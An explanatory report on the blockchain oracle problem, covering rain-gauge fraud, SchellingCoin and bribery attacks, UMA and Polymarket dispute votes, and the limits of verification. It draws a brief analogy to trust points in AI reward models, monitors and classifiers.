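# Where automated AI enforcement relies on trusted human judgment

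## The blockchain oracle problem and the terms it supplies

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies and extend together under fixed rules. Bitcoin, the first successful blockchain, records who has sent what to whom, and no bank or office keeps a master copy. Ethereum, which followed some years later, also lets users put a wide range of programs on the ledger. Such a program is called a smart contract. *Farewell to Westphalia* (Hope and Ludlow, 2025), a book in favor of blockchain governance, defines a smart contract as a contract in the form of a computer program on a blockchain. The program moves money or rights automatically when its conditions are met, without anyone's permission.

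Automated agreements on a blockchain work smoothly when their conditions concern the ledger itself. But many of the agreements people want to automate depend on outside events, such as whether a shipment arrived or who won an election. A blockchain cannot detect these events, so someone or something has to report them. Blockchain developers call the reporter an oracle. The oracle problem is that the network can check that a report arrived unaltered but not that it is true.

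The systems that now enforce rules on artificial intelligence have much the same gap. A reward model, trained on human judgments, scores another model's outputs during training. A monitor is a model that reads another model's actions or written reasoning and raises an alarm. A constitutional classifier is a filter, trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules, that separates permitted from forbidden content. An automated compliance check compares records of what an AI company or system did with the requirements of a law or policy. All four are enforcement schemes, which are automated systems that reward, block, flag or penalize behavior according to a rule. Each of them at some stage accepts a judgment about the world without checking it further, and this report calls that stage a trust point.

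No established field of research treats AI enforcement as an oracle problem, but the comparison is worth trying because blockchains present the difficulty in a simple form. The rule is public code and anyone can verify that it ran correctly, so much of what can still go wrong is in the information the code receives about the outside world.

### A crop-insurance contract

If a farmer had ordinary drought insurance, the insurer would send someone to inspect the failed crop. A parametric policy requires no proof of loss and pays out when a stated condition is met (Insurance Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026), which makes it a natural candidate for a smart contract.

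Suppose the insurer deposits $10,000 in digital currency with the contract. If less than 120 millimeters of rain falls between June 1 and August 31, the contract sends the deposit to the farmer. Otherwise, it returns the deposit to the insurer. The two parties agree on a weather service rain gauge seven miles from the farm and on a company, the oracle, that will report the gauge's published total. The contract includes the oracle's public key, a long number that anyone can use to check the company's digital signatures.

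On September 2 the company sends a signed message reporting 112 millimeters at station 417 from June 1 to August 31. Computers across the network all run the same checks on it. The signature matches the key, so the message came from whoever holds the company's private key and hasn't been altered since it was signed. The computers also confirm that the period is over, the deposit is still there, and no earlier report has released it. Because 112 is less than 120, the contract pays.

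Those checks cover only signatures, arithmetic and the order of events on the ledger. Anyone could repeat them years later and get the same result, but they don't verify how much rain fell on the farm. If a tarpaulin covered the gauge for most of July, the signature would still match and 112 would still be less than 120. If the gauge worked but the storms that filled it missed the farm, the contract would return the deposit to the insurer even though the crop was dying.

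People have covered rain gauges to collect insurance money. Two Colorado farmers, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, pleaded guilty in a scheme to defraud federal crop insurance that pays when precipitation is low. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, the conspirators tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. Esch covered gauges with farm equipment and also used methods such as filling them with silicone, cutting their wires, or detaching and tipping over the bucket that collected the rain. Jagers preferred to cover them with an agricultural disc blade. The two agreed to pay more than $6.5 million and received prison terms of two and six months.

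The fraud did not involve a blockchain. The insurance program paid because the false gauge records looked like dry weather, though people with inside knowledge could know they were false. The Colorado Sun (2024) describes a disgruntled farmhand whose job had included tampering with some of the gauges, and a private whistleblower brought a civil suit alongside the government's case. A smart contract reading the same gauges would also have paid, and it would have had no step for recovering the money unless its designers had added one.

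### What exactly the problem is

Giulio Caldarelli, a management researcher at the University of Turin, has written much of the scholarly history of oracles. In *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (December 2025), he defines the oracle problem as the inability of blockchains to verify external, real-world data independently. He argues that the problem persists because "it is epistemological rather than purely technical." A blockchain can guarantee the integrity of what is on the ledger, but not the truth of a statement that came from outside, because that depends on facts outside the ledger. A true message reading "112 millimeters" is identical to a false one, so inspecting the message cannot show whether it is true.

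Other definitions have a different emphasis. One by Curran, quoted on Encyclopedia.pub, describes a conflict between third-party oracles and "the trustless execution of smart contracts." This is a complaint about having to trust anyone in a system whose builders hoped to avoid it. A farmer and an insurer who both trust the weather service have no such complaint, but they still can't tell from the ledger whether the gauge was covered. Caldarelli's is the definition that also applies to AI, where few people promised a system without trust.

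If every computer on the network looked up the rainfall for itself, the computers could get different answers. *From Reality Keys to Oraclize* (Caldarelli, 2023) reports that Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, thought early on that such differences in outside data could fork the chain, that is, split it into incompatible versions. For example, if one computer reads 112 millimeters at noon and pays the farmer, and another reads a corrected figure of 121 an hour later and refunds the insurer, the two no longer share a ledger. Nakamoto made an exception for time locks, conditions that are false until a set moment and true forever after, because every computer can agree on those.

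Isolation therefore helps keep the copies identical, and an oracle is a deliberate exception to it. Caldarelli (2022), in *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications*, notes that ordinary transactions must pass the network's consensus procedure, while an oracle has the "privilege" of supplying data without it. The same paper divides an oracle system into a data source, a channel that carries the data, and the smart contract that uses it, and describes two ways the system can fail. An honest and well-built oracle may relay a figure that was wrong at the source, or an oracle may corrupt a correct figure through malfunction, tampering or collusion. Cryptography helps a good deal against a dishonest oracle but hardly at all when the source data is wrong.

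### Early doubts about outside data

Bitcoin's developers were uneasy about oracles from the start. In May 2011 Mike Hearn, one of the first developers, opened a wiki page on contracts that people could form "anonymously and without the need for trust." One example was a will that releases a grandfather's money to his grandson. The ledger doesn't record deaths, so about nine weeks later, in July, Hearn added a party that everyone would have to trust: "as Bitcoin nodes cannot measure arbitrary conditions, we must rely on an 'oracle'." Hearn's oracle was a server with a pair of cryptographic keys that signs a transaction on request when a user-supplied expression is true. Spending the grandfather's money required two signatures, the grandson's and the oracle's, and the oracle would sign once it had established that John Smith, born in 1950, had died.

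Gavin Andresen, another early developer, objected, "That's cheating, though, isn't it?" but conceded that all the really interesting complex contracts that came to mind needed data from outside the blockchain. Nakamoto's sketches mostly did without an arbitrator. According to Caldarelli's history, Nakamoto first proposed in a 2009 discussion of refunds that disputed coins should either go to the seller or be destroyed, so that a thief could gain nothing by cheating. Nobody would have had to determine who was right. The community rejected the idea because it punished honest buyers too heavily, and settled on a version in which a third party could return the money, which meant that someone would again have to judge disputes.

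Hearn chose the name "oracle" partly with cryptography in mind, and the word has several other technical uses. Alan Turing's oracle machine is a theoretical computer that can query a black box and get the answer in a single step. That answer is correct by definition, whereas a blockchain oracle can be wrong. An "oracle AI" is a proposed AI system that only answers questions. In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever a tester uses to judge whether a program's output is right.

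Hearn never built a working oracle, and he told Caldarelli that oracles would not become more widely used. He thought the real solution was trusted computing, meaning hardware that can prove to a remote user which program it is running.

### Proof of origin is not proof of truth

Oraclize, an early oracle company later renamed Provable, fetched data from websites and delivered it with an "authenticity proof" that the data came from the named source and that nobody had tampered with it on the way. The proof could draw on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that outsiders cannot easily interfere with. Such signed evidence of which device, program or person produced a statement is called attestation. Beniiche (2020), in *A Study of Blockchain Oracles*, wrote that the method "elegantly solves the oracle problem," since users no longer had to trust Oraclize.

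Caldarelli's 2025 paper disagrees, arguing that a cryptographic proof can show that the data did not change in delivery, but not that it was truthful. Caldarelli is right, though Beniiche's claim holds for half the problem. With the proof, the farmer no longer has to trust the messenger, but must now trust the maker of the hardware, and must still trust the weather service and anyone who can reach the gauge.

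A case in Paris in April 2026 shows how much that can matter. Polymarket, a betting site that runs on a blockchain, settled wagers on the city's daily high temperature with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal reports that on April 15 the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall when the station's reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader turned a $119 bet into a profit of $21,398. The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint with the police. Forum users suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a cordless hairdryer, but the reports do not establish a method or a culprit.

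If someone did heat the sensor, a flawless attestation would still have certified the reading, because it came from the official station and nobody needed to alter it afterwards. Suspicion arose from other measurements. An analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. A meteorologist whose company certifies parametric insurance at the airport, and who therefore watches that station closely, noticed that the humidity reading had plunged at about the same time.

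Digitally signed certificates have a less dramatic version of the same limit. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has issued academic certificates on the Bitcoin network. Anyone can upload a forged certificate, but the missing MIT signature will expose it. Caldarelli observes that when the signature is present, the reader's trust comes from the institution, not from the blockchain. If the registrar enters the wrong degree, the signature is still valid. An Italian dairy cooperative in Caldarelli's 2022 case study openly accepted this limit. It controlled the data about its own cheese and could have recorded anything on the ledger, so it planned to register only products whose provenance an outside body had already certified under Italy's protected-origin scheme. This would move the trust point from the cooperative to the certifier, which had a better reputation and less to gain.

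More records can also help. Hope and Ludlow imagine a contract for a truckload of orange juice concentrate. The store's receipt might be false, so they add the trucking firm's log, then the factory's quality records, then data from the harvesting equipment. They concede that this never reaches certainty but argue that each added record makes fraud less likely, because more people would have to lie together. A contract with a long audit trail is indeed safer than one with a single receipt, but the gain depends on the records failing independently. The Colorado scheme involved several gauges, and a second gauge adds little protection when the same person can tamper with both.

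### Standard, observation and ruling

"Was the report true?" turns out to bundle together three judgments, and the insurance contract needs all of them.

The standard is what the rule means. The farmer wanted protection from drought on the farm, but the code refers to "station 417." Somebody decided that the station could stand in for the farm, that 120 millimeters was the right threshold, and presumably what to do about days when the gauge was out of order. Insurers call the resulting gap basis risk. The gauge can be accurate and the payout can follow the terms exactly, yet a farmer with a dead crop gets nothing. Polymarket changed a standard on April 19, when it moved its Paris temperature bets to a station at Le Bourget airport. Bettors were still wagering on the temperature "in Paris," but that now meant the reading from a different thermometer.

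The observation is what happened under that standard, here the 112 millimeters. The farmers, Esch and Jagers, falsified observations by arranging for the gauges to record less rain than fell, while the government's insurance rules stayed the same.

The ruling settles a dispute about either. Suppose the insurer produces a photograph of the tarpaulin on September 3. Someone must have the authority to decide whether the photograph is genuine and whether it changes the result. If the contract gives nobody that authority, the oracle's first message becomes the ruling by default. Reality Keys, which Edmund Edgar launched in early 2014 as the first working Bitcoin oracle, provided for such disputes. It published a provisional yes or no, then waited to give either party time to pay a tip of a hundredth of a bitcoin for a human to check the answer. The team then released the cryptographic key that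 let the winner collect and deleted the loser's. A small group of people, at times Edgar alone, made the final decision. Some later designs leave it to a vote of token holders, which fails in other ways.

Improving one of these judgments tends to make the others matter more. Suppose the farmer and the insurer, after reading about Colorado, replace the single gauge with ten. An observation is now much harder to fake. But the contract needs a new standard, because the average, the median and the reading nearest the farm can fall on different sides of 120 millimeters. And if two of the ten gauges report no rain in a wet August, somebody has to rule on whether they were broken, covered or accurate.

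## How blockchains settle questions of fact and how the settlers are corrupted

Once the farmer and the insurer have ten gauges, their contract needs a procedure for turning ten reports into one answer. Developers have built several such procedures since 2014, which differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

### One feed, then several

A single data feed is the cheapest option. One company signs a number and the contract acts on it, as in the original crop policy. Polymarket uses a single feed to settle bets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall. Chainlink, an oracle network, supplies an average price at the start of the betting period and another at the end, and the contract compares the two. These bets skip the dispute procedure that Polymarket uses elsewhere, because the same two prices always give the same result.

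Traders can exploit such a feed without tampering with it. If a bet depends on the price of bitcoin at noon, a trader can raise the price with a large purchase just before noon, and the feed will accurately report the higher price. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) cites research on this kind of manipulation in markets that settle on Chainlink prices. Using an average price over time makes the manipulation more expensive, since the trader has to hold the price up for longer.

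Several reporters are harder to corrupt than one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described an early version of this safeguard in *Ethereum and Oracles* (2014). A group of named reporters, called oracles, controls the address that holds the contract's money, and the money moves only when an agreed number of them sign.

When the reports are numbers, the contract also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose nine gauges read 130 millimeters and a tenth, which someone has covered, reads zero. If the contract uses the mean, the result is 117, and the farmer collects on a drought that never happened. If it uses the median, the result is 130, and the insurer gets the deposit back. The farmer would have to cover five gauges to bring the median below 120.

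Somebody still has to choose reporters who won't collude, and those reporters must already publish the answer to the question. Weather services publish rainfall data, but nobody publishes a feed on whether a president's jacket counts as a suit, which was the subject of a $242 million market on Polymarket in 2025.

### Paying people to agree

In *SchellingCoin*, Buterin (March 2014) proposed opening the job of settling facts to many participants and paying those whose answers agreed. He began with the problem that cryptography cannot measure the temperature in Berlin. A thermometer can, "but then you need human judgement to determine which thermometers are trustworthy."

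The proposal is based on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. People who can't communicate often choose the answer that stands out, because each expects the others to pick it. In Buterin's example, two prisoners in separate rooms go free if they choose the same number from a list of eight. Seven of the numbers look arbitrary and the other is 100000, so most people choose 100000. Buterin argued that the truth stands out in the same way, because strangers can match each other's answers much more easily by reporting what happened than by telling the same lie.

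In the first round of SchellingCoin, each participant submits a hash, a digital fingerprint that commits them to an answer without revealing it. In the second round they reveal the answer, and the software checks that it matches the hash, so nobody can wait and copy the others. The software then sorts the answers and rewards everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles, without checking the answers against anything outside the vote.

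Buterin saw several weaknesses. Anyone with more than half the votes can set the median. Someone with 49% could announce a false answer in advance, and others might follow for fear of ending up in the minority. Participants who hold contracts tied to the answer might report a price slightly too high or too low while staying inside the rewarded range. To prevent this, he suggested defining the price exactly, for instance as the last asking price on one named exchange at one second. That makes the price harder to misreport, but it gives whoever chooses the exchange more control over the standard.

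In theory, even a participant with 1% of the votes could win by announcing a false answer and offering a tiny bonus for choosing it. Buterin called this "obviously absurd" in practice, because real people don't reason endlessly about what others expect others to do, and they would find it hard to switch together from the true answer to a false one.

### A bribe that costs nothing

Ten months later, *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) reported a stronger attack that Andrew Miller had devised. In theory, it works even if every voter is sure it will fail.

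Suppose 101 strangers vote on whether the summer at a farm was wet or dry, and it was actually wet. Each voter who matches the majority earns a reward P, say $5, and the others earn nothing. The farmer, who wants the insurance money, publicly promises to pay anyone who votes "dry" P plus a tiny amount ε, say $5.01 in total, but only if "wet" wins.

| | Voter says "wet" | Voter says "dry," no bribe | Voter says "dry," bribe promised |
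|---|---|---|---|
| **The majority says "wet"** | P | 0 | P + ε |
| **The majority says "dry"** | 0 | P | P |

Without the bribe, a voter does best by matching the other votes, so voters stay honest as long as they expect each other to be honest. With the bribe, "dry" pays more in both rows. A voter who expects "wet" to win earns $5.01 by saying "dry" and $5 by truthfully saying "wet". A voter who expects "dry" to win earns $5 by saying "dry" and nothing by saying "wet". If all the voters choose the higher payout, "dry" wins, the condition for the bribe is never met, and the farmer pays nobody.

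The bribe works only if voters believe the farmer will pay. If "wet" wins, at most 50 people can have voted "dry," so the largest possible bill is $250.50. The farmer can lock that sum in a smart contract that pays out automatically. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working contracts that buy votes from Ethereum's validators, who approve new entries on the ledger, and the code is public. These contracts target the ledger's own procedures, but the same kind of promise could buy an oracle vote.

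Buterin considered several fixes, including an idea from Paul Sztorc, who designed another voting oracle. Voters would put down a deposit that the minority forfeits when the vote is close. With deposits of $1,000, the farmer would have to promise each "dry" voter $1,005.01 and lock up about $50,000 to collect on a $10,000 policy. A successful attack would still cost nothing, but fewer people would have the money to mount one.

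A later vote could decide who deserved rewards in the earlier one, so an attacker would have to corrupt every future round as well. Buterin thought this fragile, because an attacker who visibly paid to corrupt one distant round could change what people expected in all the rounds before it. Voters might also organize against the briber, with 51% telling the truth and 49% collecting the bribe, but the arrangement would fail because each of the 51% would earn more by switching.

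The argument assumes that voters care only about the payments in the table. Buterin noted that Bitcoin mining has the same structure, yet miners had not sold out the network. Perhaps enough of them were altruistic, or attackers doubted they would succeed. Such a vote may therefore survive the attack, but paying people to agree gives them no reason to prefer the truth once someone outbids the payment.

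### UMA's optimistic oracle

Most questions have an obvious answer, so voting on each would be wasteful. UMA, the oracle protocol Polymarket has used since 2022, accepts a claim unless someone pays to object. Developers call this design an optimistic oracle.

Under Polymarket's rules, anyone can propose the outcome of a finished market by posting a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to dispute it by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward. A dispute leads to a new proposal, and if someone disputes that too, holders of UMA's token decide the outcome. They debate on Discord for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours.

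The vote resembles SchellingCoin with deposits. Holders stake their tokens, commit to an answer in secret and then reveal it, and each token counts as one vote. According to the Polymarket Guide, the winning answer needs at least 5 million tokens and more than 65% support. UMA's *DVM 2.0* explains that a question rolls over to the next round if the vote falls short of the required turnout or agreement. Holders who vote for the losing answer or miss the vote forfeit 0.1% of their stake, which the winning voters share.

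UMA tells its voters that majority consensus determines the correct answer. Auditors at OpenZeppelin (2022) called the voting system "the ultimate source of truth" in the protocol. The protocol therefore depends on trusting the voters, and its penalty for wrong answers falls on those who are outvoted, even if they were right.

Administrators share some of the token holders' final authority. UMA's *UMIP173 -Approve DVM Upgrade to DVM 2.0* added an emergency procedure that lets administrators bypass the vote. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes how Polymarket's newer contracts connect to a managed version of the oracle, in which administrators can restrict who proposes outcomes and control when a result becomes final.

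### What a corrupt vote has to cost

Designers of these votes consider them secure if people who corrupt a result lose at least as much as they gain. Suppose traders in a market are betting on whether two governments will sign an agreement by March 31, and the governments clearly haven't. "Yes" tokens, which pay $1 each if "Yes" wins, now sell for two cents. An attacker buys a million of them for $20,000. If the vote comes out "Yes" anyway, the tokens are worth $1 million, a profit of $980,000.

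Liu and colleagues write the requirement as r = π/α, where r is the total amount that must be staked on the vote, π is the most an attacker could gain, and α is the share of the vote needed to win. With a gain of $980,000 and a 65% majority, r is about $1.51 million. Anyone who controls 65% of that sum has $980,000 at risk, which cancels the profit. If only $1 million were staked, an attacker could gain $980,000 with a stake of $650,000, and would still profit after losing the whole stake.

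The test assumes that somebody confiscates the stake after a corrupt vote, but UMA ordinarily penalizes voters on the losing side. Attackers who win the vote count as correct, so they keep their stake and take a share of the honest voters' penalties. If the attackers had lost, they would have been fined $980 on a stake of $980,000.

UMA relies instead on the value of its token, which ought to fall if people stop trusting the oracle. According to Nethermind's *UMA Protocol*, the original aim was to keep the price of 51% of the tokens above the profit from corrupting the vote. But an attacker who buys tokens can sell them afterwards, and so loses only the drop in price.

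By a rough calculation, the attack on the agreement market would be profitable unless the token lost about 14% of its value. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the ten largest voters held 6.5 million tokens, about 30% of an average vote, which implies a turnout of some 22 million. Winning would take about 14 million tokens, worth roughly $7.2 million at the 51-cent price given in Devor's 2026 investigation for Barron's, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*. The turnout and the price come from different years, so the 14% figure is only a guide.

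Bribing existing holders could be cheaper than buying tokens. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) analyzes a similar problem in cryptocurrency mining. A small miner's choice hardly affects whether an attack succeeds, and most of the damage falls on others, so an attacker can bribe a majority for much less than the harm the attack does. The same reasoning applies to small token holders. If a scandal cut the total value of UMA tokens by $10 million, someone with a thousandth of them would lose $10,000 whichever way they had voted. The fine for a wrong vote on a $10,000 stake is $10, so a bribe needs to be only a little more than that.

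Liu and colleagues applied their test to 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets. They measured the possible gain by open interest, the money still bet on the outcome, which is a better guide than trading volume because volume counts the same token every time it changes hands. In 24 of the markets, the required stake exceeded everything UMA's voters had available. Most disputes were too small to justify an attack, on the generous assumption that attackers would forfeit their stake.

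### Five disputed markets

The best-known failed ruling came in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025, which had about $7 million in trading volume. In March someone proposed "Yes," although no qualifying agreement existed. Others challenged the proposal, but the token holders approved it. Neither the wording nor the facts were especially obscure. Liu and colleagues use the case to show that public evidence can't protect a market when the people who rule on it can ignore that evidence.

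Critics called it an attack and said that one large holder had cast about 25% of the votes. Others replied that the voters had been negligent. A quarter of the vote is well short of 65%, so many other holders must have voted the same way, whether they were careless, had bets of their own or expected "Yes" to win. UMA pays voters who end up in the majority, so a holder who doesn't study the evidence can do well by following the largest wallets, which makes negligence about as worrying as an attack.

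Three larger disputes were about which standard to apply. One was over a 2025 market on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. The market drew $242 million in trading when all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million. Photographs showed exactly what Zelensky had worn, so the question was whether it counted as a suit. A "Yes" answer on July 1 was disputed, and the final answer was "No," in line with a May ruling on a similar outfit. A menswear expert told Wired that the clothes met the technical definition of a suit, but that "most people would not think of that as a suit."

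Losing traders accused UMA's largest holders of manipulation. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, replied that there was "no evidence of manipulation of UMA," and The Defiant also reported no proof. The question was worded so loosely that honest voters could have reached the same answer as corrupt ones.

The next dispute was over a bitcoin sale by Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin. In a market with more than $60 million in volume, traders bet on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. On June 1, the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) notes that versions of the market with later deadlines had already settled as "Yes" without dispute, so people agreed that the sale had happened. They disagreed over whether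 it counted, because nobody outside the company had known about it in May. Polymarket told voters in a bulletin that later confirmation did not qualify, and the market settled as "No."

Two weeks later, a dispute over the word "permanent" held up a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a permanent end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Even if an agreement promises permanence, nobody can observe it on the day of signing. The decision went to token holders, nine of whom controlled half the voting power.

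A smaller market depended on an observable fact, whether President Trump had talked to Chinese president Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed it. In Devor's account, the odds of "Yes" climbed as high as 96.5% on March 29, with no fresh news of a call, after a holder with roughly 10% of the vote announced on Discord that he or she was voting "Yes." Polymarket then declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting." Dozens of voters switched sides, and about $12 million in bets settled as "No."

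In 2014 Buterin worried that a large voter could move the others by announcing a vote in advance. Here 10% was enough to move the betting odds, and a clarification from Polymarket, which casts no votes, was enough to change the result. Officially such clarifications can't change the fundamental intent of a question, but in practice every voter can use them to judge how the others are likely to vote.

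### Voters with bets

Polymarket's website calls UMA token holders "an impartial arbiter." Two investigations in May 2026 checked this claim against public blockchain records, which show both votes and bets.

The Wall Street Journal found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Journal also found that at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer in roughly one in five disputes, and that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. *Strange Judges* puts this at more than 300 disputes over the year that the Journal studied.

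Barron's found conflicts to be more common. Devor drew a random sample of 50 disputes from a recent four-month period, and in 36 of them (72%) some voters had active bets on the market they were judging. In every case they voted in line with their bets. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 72% and one in five. The two newspapers covered different periods and may have matched wallets to bettors in different ways.

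The perfect match between bets and votes is suspicious but doesn't prove that voters acted out of self-interest, because someone who believes that Trump and Xi never spoke has a reason both to bet on "No" and to vote "No." To separate belief from self-interest, an investigator would need to examine how people voted when they had bet against the side that the evidence clearly favored. Lambur told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome and were "meaningless to the final resolution." Polymarket pointed to the penalties for incorrect votes, though UMA defines an incorrect vote as one that lost.

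One voter, known as Scout, defended the practice openly. The voting group UMA.rocks had removed Scout, a prominent member, over allegations of market manipulation. Scout told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest." Scout has a point, because the people who have followed an obscure question closely enough to judge it are often those with money on it, and a $10 penalty won't persuade anyone else to spend an evening researching it.

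A bet also differs from Miller's bribe, which pays when the false answer loses and so can sway even a voter who has no influence. A bet pays only when the bettor's side wins, so a small holder gains almost nothing by voting dishonestly. The temptation is greatest for holders with enough tokens to change the result, and in most disputes a handful of wallets come close to having that many.

However, disputes are rare. Polymarket says that 0.21% of its markets went to a UMA vote over twelve months. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently counts 4,334 disputes among 2,123,464 proposals up to September 2026, or about 0.2%. Many of the votes are also routine. In the records of 3,323 votes that Liu and colleagues collected, 54% ended in the verdict "too early," meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one.

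For an ordinary bet on a basketball game, then, the oracle works cheaply and the vote hardly matters. The percentage is less reassuring for large political markets, because it gives a $345 million market the same weight as one worth a few hundred dollars. It also misses false proposals that nobody challenged. A trader who notices a false proposal but expects the token holders to uphold it has no reason to risk $750 on a challenge, so the market is counted as undisputed.

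### A reviewer above the vote

In 2026, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Yale and Duke, published a proposal for repairing the system. They object that in UMA and similar designs, "the winning vote itself defines the protocol-correct outcome." If an attacker controls the vote, the rules contain no other standard for calling the result wrong. Their proposal keeps the vote and adds a trusted reviewer who can punish the voters afterwards.

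Proposals and challenges work much as they do now. When a market goes to a vote, the protocol estimates, generally from open interest, the most that anyone could gain from a false answer, and calculates the required stake. It announces a reward, and voters decide how much of their stake to commit to that market. The vote goes ahead only if they commit enough. The same stake can back several markets at once, so a rule stops it from being counted twice. For example, a voter with $1 million can't be the sole backing for two markets that each require $600,000.

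The market pays out as soon as the vote decides it, but the winning voters' stake stays locked for a period (48 hours in the simulation) during which anyone can post a bond and appeal. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, the payout stands, but the voters behind it lose their stake and reward, and that money compensates the traders they harmed. This closes the gap in UMA's penalties, because voters can now be punished for a wrong vote even when they are in the majority. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, no group of voters can profit from corrupting a market that meets the stake requirement.

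Voters also need a reason to do the work. The paper estimates the necessary rewards from Polymarket's past disputes and UMA voters' actual holdings. It has no data on what it costs a voter to check an answer, so it simulates average costs of 20 cents for a check with AI assistance, $1 for about five minutes of a person's time and $4 for about twenty minutes. For 99% of the markets with enough stake, the required reward was at most about $20, $120 and $480 respectively. Even the highest figure is below the $750 bond that the loser of a dispute already forfeits.

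The rewards are so low partly because the protocol can often meet its stake requirement with one or a few large holders. This saves money, but it leaves the verdict to the same small group of holders, and the protocol has to rely on the threat of review to keep them honest.

The proof also assumes that every market has a definite correct answer and that a voter can learn it by doing the work of checking. The paper explicitly excludes ambiguous markets from its model, giving the Zelensky suit and the Strategy sale as examples. The Iran market also looks ambiguous. Of the large disputes, the protocol would clearly have helped only with the minerals deal, where the question had a definite answer and the voters got it wrong.

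The other assumption is that someone appeals every corrupt result and that the reviewer always decides correctly. Voters who stand to lose their entire stake will try to predict the reviewer's decision. That is the same as looking for the truth if the reviewer is careful and honest, but if the reviewer is biased or bribed, the penalties push every voter toward the reviewer's error, much more strongly than UMA's 0.1% penalty would. An attacker would then do better to target the reviewer, whose decisions control all the stake, instead of the token holders.

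The paper doesn't say who the reviewer should be. Polymarket's competitor Kalshi keeps the final say on all its markets, so traders can at least complain to a regulated company. Polymarket already acts as an informal reviewer. Besides issuing bulletins, it once refunded traders after a vote, declaring that "UMA got this resolution wrong." Some developers would have a language model settle disputes, but someone would then need to check its makers and instructions.

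Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how its markets settle, but traders sued the company in July 2026 over the Strategy ruling. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported that month on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding the truth is open to manipulation. A judge may now have to decide what counted as selling bitcoin by May 31.

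## Does every automated rule about the world end in a trusted judgment?

The dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale went from a proposer to token holders, with a bulletin from Polymarket along the way, and may now end with a judge. Each new reviewer changed who had the last word, but somebody always had it. It is tempting to conclude that any automated rule about the outside world must end this way, whether a blockchain or an AI company enforces it. The argument for that conclusion has five premises:

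1. The rule concerns a fact outside the system that enforces it.
2. The system acts on a representation of that fact, such as a number, a message or a label.
3. Nothing inside the system shows that the representation is true.
4. Any added checker needs inputs of its own, so checking has to stop somewhere.
5. Where checking stops, people rely on a human judgment.

The crop policy fits all five. The contract can't observe a drought, so it acts on a message about one. If the insurer sent an inspector to check the gauge, the contract would depend on the inspector's report instead. By the time it eventually pays, it has relied on someone's unverified claim.

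Hope and Ludlow compare oracles to sense organs and connect them to the old philosophical problem of how anyone can know that their senses report the external world correctly. The problem is milder for a blockchain in one respect, because a farmer can walk over to the gauge and look under the tarpaulin, while nobody can step outside their own senses to check them.

### Where checking stops

Ancient Greek skeptics had a general argument that checking can't be completed. Sextus Empiricus recorded it around 200 AD, drawing on a set of arguments that tradition credits to an earlier skeptic, Agrippa. People who are asked to justify a belief, and then each reason they offer for it, can give new reasons forever, repeat an earlier one, or stop at something they merely assert. The skeptics held that none of these justifies the belief.

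All three happen in oracle design. Hope and Ludlow run into the endless series when they imagine drones that verify a farm's harvest records, and then "drones to audit the drones." A technician who calibrates two rain gauges against each other is reasoning in a circle, because the gauges will agree even if both read 10% low. A contract that accepts the weather service's published total stops at that figure, with no further check.

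An automated scheme has to reach a verdict after a finite number of checks, so in practice it can't rely on an endless series of them. It also can't suspend judgment, as the skeptics recommended. If the crop contract waits forever for better evidence, the farmer doesn't get paid, which is the same outcome as a ruling for the insurer. A working scheme must therefore contain circles, unsupported stops or both. But the trilemma doesn't imply that the stop has to be a human being, or that all stops are equally bad.

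### Rules that need no observation

Some automated rules don't concern the outside world. For example, a smart contract that checks only an account's balance on its own ledger needs no oracle.

Machine-checked proof is a more important exception. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A relatively small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to observe or vote on anything. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no mathematician can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. If a paper includes a Lean proof, they can build on the result regardless of who wrote it or where it appeared.

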